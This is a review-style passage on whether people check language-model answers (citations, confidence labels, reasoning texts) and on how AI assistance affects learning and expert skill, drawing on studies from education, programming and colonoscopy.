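People may still not check an answer when checking is made easier. *PaperTrail* (Martin-Boyle, Leckey and colleagues, 2026) introduces a tool for researchers who ask a language model about scientific papers. The tool splits the model's answer and the papers into individual claims, matches them, and marks claims in the answer that the papers do not support. It also lists claims in the papers that the answer left out, which an ordinary citation cannot show.

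In a test of PaperTrail, 26 researchers each edited two pieces of model-written text, one with PaperTrail and one with a version that showed ordinary citations. PaperTrail significantly lowered their trust in the model, but it did not change how confident they were in their edited text or how much they relied on the model's wording. Participants liked the idea of the detailed breakdown, but they found that it cluttered the screen, and they had limited time.

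Martin-Boyle and colleagues measured reliance by edit distance, the smallest number of character changes needed to turn the model's text into the participant's version, adjusted for length. This measure could miss useful checking. A researcher who finds that "12%" should be "21%" changes two characters, and one who verifies every claim and finds no errors changes nothing. Someone who rewrites a paragraph for style, without opening any papers, would seem to rely on the model much less than either. With only 26 people, the study could also have missed a modest effect. Still, the study is a good reason not to treat lower trust as evidence that people are checking.

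### How people read a model's reasoning

Readers also struggle to work out from a model's written reasoning how it reached an answer. Du and colleagues found that language models were poor at spotting the important steps by reading the reasoning. *Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts* (Levy, Elyoseph and Goldberg, 2025) tested people and measured importance differently.

The researchers took the reasoning that two open models, DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3-32B, had written for 15 school maths problems, deleted one sentence at a time, and had the model write a later sentence again. If the meaning of the later sentence changed, they counted the deleted sentence as a cause of it. They then showed 80 people with university degrees a marked sentence and four earlier ones, and asked which of the four would change the marked sentence if it were deleted. As a hint, participants saw how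 the new version of the marked sentence began. Each person answered 50 questions, and the best scorers received bonuses.

Participants chose correctly 29% of the time, and guessing would have given 25%. Nobody reached 50%. People who took longer over a question did no better, and neither did those with a technical background. On 25 questions, at least half the participants chose the same sentence, but that sentence was correct on only ten. Guessing would get at least ten of the 25 right about 7% of the time.

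One of the problems shows what went wrong. James runs three 60-metre sprints, three times a week, and the marked sentence gives the length of each sprint as 60 metres. One option is an earlier sentence that gives the same distance, but deleting it made no difference, presumably because the number was still in the problem. The correct choice was "Hmm, let me break this down step by step." Without that sentence, the model instead wrote about what it should find first.

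This example also suggests a narrower reading of the result than Levy and colleagues give it. The test shows that people cannot predict which sentences influence the text that follows, at least in easy maths problems, but it does not show that they misunderstand the argument. Deleting a single sentence cannot reveal the influence of a fact that appears twice, a weakness shared by leave-one-out tests on training data. And deleting a phrase like "step by step" may change the order in which the model writes things down without affecting the calculation. A participant who chose the wrong sentence could therefore still have understood why James runs 540 metres.

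Scores depended more on the model than on the type of participant. Participants scored 37.8% on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning and 20.9% on Qwen's, the latter worse than they would have scored by guessing. Something in Qwen's text seems to have led them to the wrong sentences, so developers can't assume that test results for one model's reasoning apply to another's.

Before their main experiment, Kim and colleagues had 16 people think aloud while using ChatGPT. Nine treated its answers as at least partly an account of how it had reached them, some because the answers came in steps and others because they included citations. Three participants who knew a lot about language models firmly rejected this idea.

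### Links to exact passages

When a claim links to a 40-page report, the reader has to find the relevant sentence. Linking directly to that sentence, or showing it beside the claim, could cut the time needed to check it from several minutes to a few seconds.

Readers seem to prefer quick checks. In a user study of several chatbots, *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References* (2026) found that people hovered over references more often than they clicked on them. ChatGPT had the highest rates, at about 22% for hovering and 12% for clicking. Users stayed satisfied even with chatbots whose references were less accurate, so a company that tracks only satisfaction would have little reason to fix inaccurate references.

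People say that they check more than this. Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026) surveyed 1,000 US users of AI for *When Should I Trust This?* and found that most verify answers at least some of the time, mainly by searching elsewhere or looking at sources. Both findings could be true, because someone who checks one answer in ten does verify some of the time, and a search in another window isn't recorded as a click on a reference. People also check more when they are watched. Participants opened sources in 64% of cases in Kim and colleagues' think-aloud study, but in only 26% in the online experiment.

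Checking takes time even when the links are good. In the online experiment, people who opened a link spent 2.11 minutes on a question, while those who had links but didn't open them spent 1.08. Those who opened a link were also more accurate, by 6.9 percentage points when Theta was right and 12.8 when it was wrong. With a model that is right 80% of the time, opening links for 100 questions would take an extra 103 minutes and yield about eight more right answers, or roughly 13 minutes for each. That is worth the time when a wrong answer could do harm, as with a drug dose, but not when the question is trivial.

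*Exploring Musical Roots* (Barnett, Flores Garcia and Pardo, 2024) presents a way to find training music that resembles a generated piece, so that users do not unknowingly copy another artist. A musician can check for copying in seconds by playing the closest matching clip and judging the resemblance. But a developer cannot learn from a similarity measure whether musicians would listen to the matches, or change anything after hearing them.

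### Doubts beside the claims

A chatbot could instead mark the claims most likely to be wrong, so that users know which ones to check. One person Warren and colleagues interviewed wanted to use a confidence rating to decide how much research to do.

People disagree about what such a rating means. Suppose a chatbot puts "85% confidence" under an answer that contains 20 statements. Some of the eight people interviewed would have taken this as an 85% chance that the answer is right. Others would have taken it to mean that 85% of the answer is accurate, which is 17 statements out of 20, or that 85% of it comes from the cited source. Several switched between meanings during the interview. One thought that high confidence meant the system had already verified the answer and there was no need to check it again, so a rating meant to direct this person's checking would discourage it instead.

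Warren and colleagues then ran an experiment with 5,151 people. They varied whether a chatbot's answer about gardening, maths or medicine was right, and whether it came with a confidence label, a percentage, source information or no indicator. The indicators had small effects on how accurate and trustworthy people thought the chatbot was, and these effects disappeared once people learned whether the answer was right. People were sceptical of medical answers whatever the indicator. The experiment measured perceptions, so it doesn't show whether the indicators would have led anyone to check an answer or reject a wrong one.

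Warren and colleagues also cite a study in which highlighting the uncertain parts of a model's output reduced overreliance but made people reject more correct answers. False alarms make this worse. If a chatbot flags 40 of 100 answers, including 15 of the 20 wrong ones, 25 of the 40 flagged answers are correct. A user who keeps finding nothing wrong with flagged answers may well start to ignore the flags.

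A warning that names the problem is probably more useful than a number. *Explainability + Trust*, from Google PAIR's design guide, describes a running app that suggests an evening route. It recommends telling the runner that the app has no data on street lights, so that she knows what to check, rather than just telling her to be careful. A chatbot could similarly point out that the page it cites for a visa fee is two years old. The guide does not report an experiment testing its advice.

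### Committing first, and detail on demand

Designers can also make people think before they see the model's answer, for example by asking them to write down their own. Researchers call such measures cognitive forcing. According to *Signals, Evidence, and Context*, experiments suggest they may reduce overreliance but require more effort.

Asking users to write down their own answer before they see the model's helps more or less depending on what they already know. An accountant who estimates a tax bill at £4,000 and then sees the model's figure of £14,000 has a specific reason to look for a mistake. On questions like Kim and colleagues', which most people get wrong, a user's first guess would mostly make them doubt correct answers. The step also takes time, even for users who would have checked anyway. At two minutes per answer, 100 questions take over three hours. Asking only about the ten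 decisions with the most serious consequences takes 20 minutes and would annoy people much less.

Showing detail only on request keeps the screen clear, which might have helped PaperTrail's users. Google PAIR recommends a short partial explanation, with more available to anyone who is curious. But participants in Kim and colleagues' study could open the sources and mostly didn't, so most readers will miss whatever a designer hides. The sentence that supports a claim, or a note that no source supports it, should therefore be visible from the start. The rest of the source can be shown on request, along with the reasoning text, which readers are more likely to misinterpret.

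## Effects on human skill and thinking

People who check a model's answers need to know enough to recognise mistakes. If using the model stops them from learning, or makes them forget what they knew, the sources and explanations it gives will become less useful for catching mistakes.

### Performance with the tool and ability without it

Suppose a trainee accountant puts 60 of 100 expenses into the right tax category on her own, and 90 with a model's help. After a month of working with the model, she has to manage without it and gets 65 right. She has improved, but another trainee who started at the same level and worked alone for the month now gets 75. The model's effect on her skill is the difference between the two trainees when neither has it:

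$$\text{effect on skill} = 65 - 75 = -10.$$

An employer who looks only at finished work would see the 90 and miss the lost 10.

A good study of how a tool affects people's skills randomly assigns them to two groups, gives only one group the tool, and then tests everyone without it. Ideally, it tests them again weeks later, because people forget. The result also depends on what the other group does, since a chatbot may teach less than a good textbook but more than no instruction. A study that only compares the same people before and after they get the tool has no comparison group, so anything else that changed in the meantime could explain the result.

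The trainee in this example has learned less than she could have, but she has not lost a skill. Most of the experiments measure this kind of reduced learning.

### Practising with the answers at hand

The best-known trial took place at a Turkish high school in autumn 2023. Bastani, Bastani and colleagues (2024), in *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning*, gave nearly a thousand students one of three kinds of help with maths practice. Some had GPT Base, which worked much like ChatGPT. Others had GPT Tutor, the same model with the correct solutions and instructions to give hints instead of answers. The rest had only their books and notes. After each session, every student took an exam on similar problems without any help. The table gives average scores, adjusted for earlier grades and other differences.

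| Help during practice | Practice score | Exam score, without help |
|---|---|---|
| Books and notes | 28.4% | 32.1% |
| GPT Base | 42.1% | 26.7% |
| GPT Tutor | 64.5% | 31.7% |

GPT Base raised practice scores by almost half and lowered exam scores by 17%. GPT Tutor more than doubled practice scores but made no clear difference to exam scores. Students with GPT Base did not think they had learned less, and those with GPT Tutor overestimated how well they had done on the exam. A company that surveys its staff about what they learn from a chatbot could therefore overestimate how much they are learning.

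GPT Base was also often wrong, answering correctly only 51% of the time when the researchers sent it the students' most common message, "What is the answer?" The researchers think students did badly mainly because they used GPT Base as a crutch. *Generative AI Can Harm Learning*, an earlier version of the paper, reports little sign that GPT Base's logical errors in practice made students worse at the matching exam problems. But the same analysis estimates an exam loss of 3.5 points, with a standard error of 2.7, on problems that GPT Base always got right, so it can't rule out that a reliable chatbot would have done no harm. The GPT Tutor results don't settle this either, because GPT Tutor both had the right solutions and withheld them from students, and the effects of these two differences can't be separated.

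In *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026) gave US adults fraction problems to solve. Some worked with an assistant based on GPT-5, which had the solution to each problem so that it wouldn't give wrong answers. The researchers then took the assistant away without warning and set three more problems. In the first experiment, people who had used the assistant solved 57% of these, compared with 74% for the others.

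That gap is probably too large. The researchers had dropped anyone who solved fewer than three of the first twelve problems, but weaker participants in the AI group could avoid being dropped by asking the assistant. The researchers kept 97% of the AI group but only 74% of the control group. In a second experiment with 585 people, they screened everyone with a test before the assistant appeared, and the gap shrank to 71% against 77%. The AI group also gave up on more problems, but this difference was no longer statistically significant.

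In the second experiment, 61% of those with the assistant said they had mainly used it to get answers. They solved 65% of the final problems, compared with 76% for those who had asked for hints or clarification. The groups had done about equally well on the first test, but participants chose how to use the assistant, so the hints may not explain the difference. Pay did not depend on correct answers, so people had little reason to persist. It's more likely that participants had practised less or had got used to not trying than that they had forgotten how to subtract fractions, since the final test came within minutes.

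### Programmers and code they did not write

In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) asked 52 programmers to complete two tasks with Trio, a Python library for running several operations at once. None of them had used Trio before. Everyone could search the web, and half also had a chatbot that could write the full solution. Afterwards, all took a quiz on Trio without AI.

The chatbot group scored 4.15 points lower out of 27, or about 15 percentage points. The paper and the averages in Anthropic's summary put the gap at 17%, though the summary's chart shows a smaller one. The gap was largest on questions about finding errors in code, the skill a person needs most to supervise a model. The group without the chatbot had run into more errors and had to fix them, with a median of three errors compared with one. The chatbot group was not significantly faster.

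Shen and Tamkin watched the screen recordings and sorted the chatbot users into six patterns.

| How they used the chatbot | People | Time | Quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write all the code | 4 | 19.5 min | 39% |
| Started with questions, then handed over the coding | 4 | 22 min | 35% |
| Had it find and fix errors repeatedly | 4 | 31 min | 24% |
| Asked only about concepts | 7 | 22 min | 65% |
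| Asked for code with explanations | 3 | 24 min | 68% |
| Had it write code, then asked about the code | 2 | 24 min | 86% |

The twelve people in the first three rows averaged 33%, and the twelve in the last three averaged 69%, about the same as people without the chatbot. This is encouraging for anyone who wants models to explain their outputs, but the 86% average comes from only two people, and the more curious programmers may simply have asked more questions. Effort alone didn't seem to help, since people who typed out the chatbot's code by hand learned no more than those who pasted it.

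The experiment lasted about an hour, and the researchers told participants to finish as fast as possible. A real job would give people more reason to learn the library. In the pilot studies, 25% to 35% of the people who were supposed to work without AI used it anyway, so the researchers moved to a platform where they could record screens. Online experiments that only ask participants not to use AI, as Liu and colleagues did, may have the same problem.

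Many programmers now use agents that edit the code directly, and these seem to leave people knowing even less about it. In *(Im)Paired Programming*, Balepur, Baumler and colleagues (2026) had 54 computer science students build a variant of noughts and crosses as a web page. They compared an agent that changed the students' files with a chatbot that gave only short, generic snippets, so that students had to write or adapt the code themselves. The agent's users finished faster, met more of the requirements and preferred the agent, but they did much worse on questions about their own code, such as which functions it contained and what a given piece was for.

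The students then had to add features without the agent. Those who had used it did slightly better overall, probably because they started from better code. When Balepur and colleagues compared students whose first versions were equally good, the chatbot users did better. This comparison is unreliable because the agent affected how good the first versions were. A chatbot user whose first version was as good as an agent user's was probably a stronger programmer to begin with.

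*Faster Completion, Less Learning* (2026) examines millions of interactions on a commercial maths platform over the eleven quarters after ChatGPT appeared. It compares problems that students could easily hand to a chatbot with those they could not, and supervised work with unsupervised work. It finds that students spent less time on the problems and learned less from them. The study did not assign chatbots at random, so it is weaker evidence of cause and effect than a randomised trial, but it covers a far longer period than a single lesson.

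### Losing a skill one already has

Evidence that experts lose established skills when they use AI comes mainly from colonoscopy, in which a doctor uses a camera to check the bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. The AI used there marks suspicious spots on the screen without giving reasons, and it is not a language model.

*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) covers 19 doctors at four Polish centres that introduced an AI system in late 2021. Each doctor had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies. The centres used the system only on some days, so the researchers could compare examinations done without AI in the three months before and after its introduction. Doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of these examinations before the introduction (226 of 795) and 22.4% after it (145 of 648).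 At the earlier rate, they would have found adenomas in about 39 more patients in the later period.

The study included no centres that went without AI over the same months. *Augmentation or erosion* (2026), a review of AI in clinical reasoning, lists general trends, changes in the mix of patients and the time of year as other possible explanations. In Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025), Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, warns against concluding that AI alone caused the drop. Patients in the second period were slightly younger, which lowers the chance of adenomas, but more of them were men, which raises it. Adjusting for age and sex did not remove the effect. The number of advanced adenomas, the more dangerous kind, barely changed, but they were too rare for this to be very reassuring.

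Two later studies found no decline. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 Norwegian doctors through more than 5,000 colonoscopies before, during and after a period with AI. They measured how many examinations found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres, which is a rougher measure than how many found an adenoma. The six experienced doctors found such a polyp in 28.3% of examinations before they used AI and 27.2% afterwards. For the seven less experienced doctors, the rate rose from 31.9% to 39.5% with AI and then fell to 36.3% without it. Some of these seven did only a few examinations in the last period, and the gain almost disappeared once the researchers allowed for differences between the doctors, so the study doesn't clearly show that they learned anything from the AI either.

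In Poland, the odds of finding an adenoma fell by 31%. The Norwegian data on experienced doctors are compatible with a fall of up to 24% in the odds of finding a polyp, so a drop as large as the Polish one is unlikely, but a smaller one is possible. Yuichi Mori worked on both studies, which makes the disagreement harder to attribute to rival groups of researchers.

The other study, by Okumura and colleagues, followed doctors at a single centre for three years. *Long-term learning and not deskilling* (2025), an editorial in the journal *Endoscopy*, reports that doctors who were already good at finding adenomas got better even without the AI, while weaker ones neither improved nor declined. The study team included developers of the AI system. Given the three studies, there is a real possibility that experts lose skill, but nobody has established that they do. A hospital could check for this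 cheaply by switching the AI off on some days and tracking what its doctors find.

### Help that teaches

AI can also help people learn more. In *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, Contractor and Reyes (2026) had undergraduates study an unfamiliar topic and write an essay under supervision, with or without AI. The students then took one test straight away and another a week later, both without AI. Those who had used AI did better on the first test and kept a smaller advantage a week later. The advantage lasted for students who had used the AI as a tutor but faded for those who had it write for them.

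This result is more consistent with the others than it seems. Students with AI spent less time writing and more time reading and looking for information, and the test measured their knowledge of the topic. A test of essay writing might have shown the opposite. Using a tool can help people learn about a subject while giving them less practice at a task, so a study that measures only one of these effects will miss the other.

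Pardos and Bhandari (2024), in *ChatGPT-generated help produces learning gains equivalent to human tutor-authored help*, tested written hints for maths problems on 274 people. Hints from ChatGPT led to significant learning gains compared with no help, and these gains did not differ significantly from those from hints written by human tutors.

People may learn much less from an AI's explanation when it comes with the answer. In *Do People Engage Cognitively with AI?* (2022), Gajos and Mamykina asked people to make decisions about nutrition with simulated AI advice. When people saw a recommendation and an explanation, they made better decisions but showed no measurable learning. The same happened when they had to choose before seeing the advice, a design that may reduce overreliance. They learned only when they got the explanation without the recommendation and had to work out the answer themselves.

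People often need an AI assistant to give them answers. *Contrastive Explanations That Anticipate Human Misconceptions Can Improve Human Decision-Making Skills*, by Buçinca and colleagues, describes a system that does this while also trying to improve people's own decisions. It predicts what a person would probably choose and explains why the AI's choice differs. If someone tends to pick fruit juice as the healthy option and the AI recommends water, such a system might explain that the juice contains as much sugar as the lemonade, instead of listing the benefits of water. In an experiment with 628 people, these explanations improved people's later decisions without AI more than ordinary explanations did, and their decisions with AI were just as accurate. The method depends on correctly predicting the user's mistake, which is easier for a common misconception than for an expert's unusual one.

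A Stanford review of research on AI in education found that only 52 of 1,686 papers, about 3%, could test cause and effect, Education Week reported in *Is AI Good or Bad for Learning?* (November 2026). Students generally learned more when AI explained things or gave them practice than when it did the work for them, but neither use helped consistently.

### What experts can learn from a model

In all of these studies, people learn things that other people already know. In *Bridging the Human-AI Knowledge Gap*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023) attempted the harder task of finding ideas in AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that learned chess by playing against itself, and teaching them to grandmasters.

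Researchers searched AlphaZero's internal activations for directions that separated the lines of play it chose from worse ones it had considered. They kept a direction only if the idea it represented was uncommon in human games and a weaker version of AlphaZero could learn it from examples. Four grandmasters then tried to solve positions that illustrated these ideas, studied AlphaZero's moves in them, and tried new positions based on the same ideas. All four did better on the new positions than on the first set.

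The study had no comparison group, so some of the improvement may have come from the grandmasters getting used to this type of puzzle. They also saw only positions and moves, with no explanation in words. That might be enough for people who have spent their lives studying chess, but it would hardly work for a loan applicant. Still, the study suggests that researchers can use a model's internal computation to teach people as well as to check the model's explanations.

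In September 2026, 25 winners of the Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics, published *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*. They accept that AI can now solve major open problems, but argue that companies harm the field by treating famous problems as a benchmark. In their view, the real goal is understanding, and solving a problem is only a proxy for it. People used to gain much of that understanding while trying and failing to solve a problem.

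The statement is an expert judgement, not a measurement. Mathematicians can study an AI's proof as the grandmasters studied AlphaZero's moves, provided they can follow it, and a short proof with a new idea may teach them a great deal. But a computer can confirm that a proof is correct without making it any easier to read, and a company that wants only to announce a solution has little reason to make the proof readable. Shen and Tamkin's programmers had the same choice on a smaller scale, and those who stopped when the code ran learned little about the library.

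### Whether sources keep people reading

A model that shows its sources could help people keep some skills that an answer alone would not exercise, such as reading original documents, judging which authorities to trust and knowing whom to ask. These habits seem to be weakening among programmers. In a survey for *Perceived Differences in Activity and Experience* (2026), developers compared their work with and without AI on 26 items. Searching documentation or forums fell the most with AI, and reading documentation and talking through problems with colleagues also fell. Respondents reported finding and fixing bugs about as often with AI as without it, but stepping through code to see what it does much less often.

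*Verification-Conditioned Use* (2026) reports on interviews about how junior developers learn. In 12 of 13 interviews, people said that juniors no longer asked senior colleagues basic questions because AI answered them. Juniors still asked about project conventions, business rules and the overall design. Seniors no longer have to explain syntax, but they also have fewer chances to notice that a junior has misunderstood something. Both studies rely on self-reports, and the students in the Turkish trial misjudged their own learning.

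None of the experiments above tests whether citations would change these effects. The main reason to doubt it is that most people in Kim and colleagues' experiment never opened a link, so the citations gave them no practice in reading sources. Even a reader who opens every link practises only part of the skill, because the software has already found the sources. However, the students in Contractor and Reyes's study read and searched more when they had AI, so a chatbot doesn't necessarily replace reading. A citation that names a person could also show a new employee who in the company knows about export licences, which an unsourced answer wouldn't do.

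An employer could test how chatbots affect new staff's ability to find and check information themselves by randomly assigning them to use a chatbot without sources, the same chatbot with sources, or only a search engine. A month later, without any AI, all of them would have to find the rule for an unusual case, choose between two documents that disagree, and name a colleague who could settle it. *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* (2026), which proposes a protocol for testing whether people can verify claims after using AI, concludes that no existing study can replace a delayed test of this skill. One study it reviews followed people for several weeks and found that they did better while the AI helped them, but their accuracy on new items just after using it declined.

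Designers have proposed explanations meant to build expertise. *Reimagining explainability in expert contexts* (Simkute, 2024), for example, proposes them for professionals such as doctors and journalists. It is still an open question whether such designs leave people more capable a year later.

### Pro-worker AI and expertise theft

Even people who keep their skills may find that employers no longer pay for them. Acemoglu, Autor and Johnson (2026), in *Building pro-worker artificial intelligence*, call a technology pro-worker if it makes "human skills and expertise more valuable by expanding worker capabilities". They illustrate this with three imaginary tools for aircraft mechanics:

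- The first tells an untrained person which screw to turn. Airlines then have no reason to pay for a mechanic's training.
- The second helps a trained mechanic diagnose difficult faults and practise on realistic cases. It makes mechanics more capable, but it also lets beginners compete with veterans.
- The third helps mechanics learn to maintain spacecraft, a new line of work in which few people have experience.

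Only technologies that create new tasks, like the third tool, count as clearly pro-worker. Acemoglu and colleagues argue that companies invest too little in such tools, partly because automation looks more profitable and partly because the AI industry aims to build machines that surpass people at everything.

The economist Joshua Gans objects that the definition contradicts itself. Expertise commands high pay partly because it is scarce, so a tool that gives more people a capability tends to make it less valuable. Universal education likewise ended the advantage once held by the few who could read, yet nobody calls it bad for workers. Gans also complains that the proposed policies, which range from tax reform to looser licensing, do not follow from any specific market failure.

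Gans is right about the definition, though Acemoglu and colleagues partly anticipate the objection. They class tools that spread expertise as ambiguous, not harmful, and say that a technology can be desirable without being pro-worker. But the "pro-worker" label is a poor guide to designing explanations, because an explanation that teaches a beginner what only experts knew would succeed by every measure in the learning experiments and could still lower the experts' pay. Comparing the first two tools is more useful, because both could lead to the same repair but only the second leaves the mechanic able to tell when the advice is wrong.

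Acemoglu and colleagues also propose intellectual property protections for workers' expertise, to discourage "expertise theft". Gans takes this to mean stronger copyright enforcement. If so, the protections would do little for a call-centre agent whose chats trained a customer service bot. Copyright protects the wording of a text, not the knowledge of how to calm an angry customer, and the employer probably owns the chats anyway. A right to be paid for that knowledge would have to come from an employment contract, a union agreement or a new law. To use any of these, the agent would have to show that the company had trained the bot on her chats, and only the company has the record.
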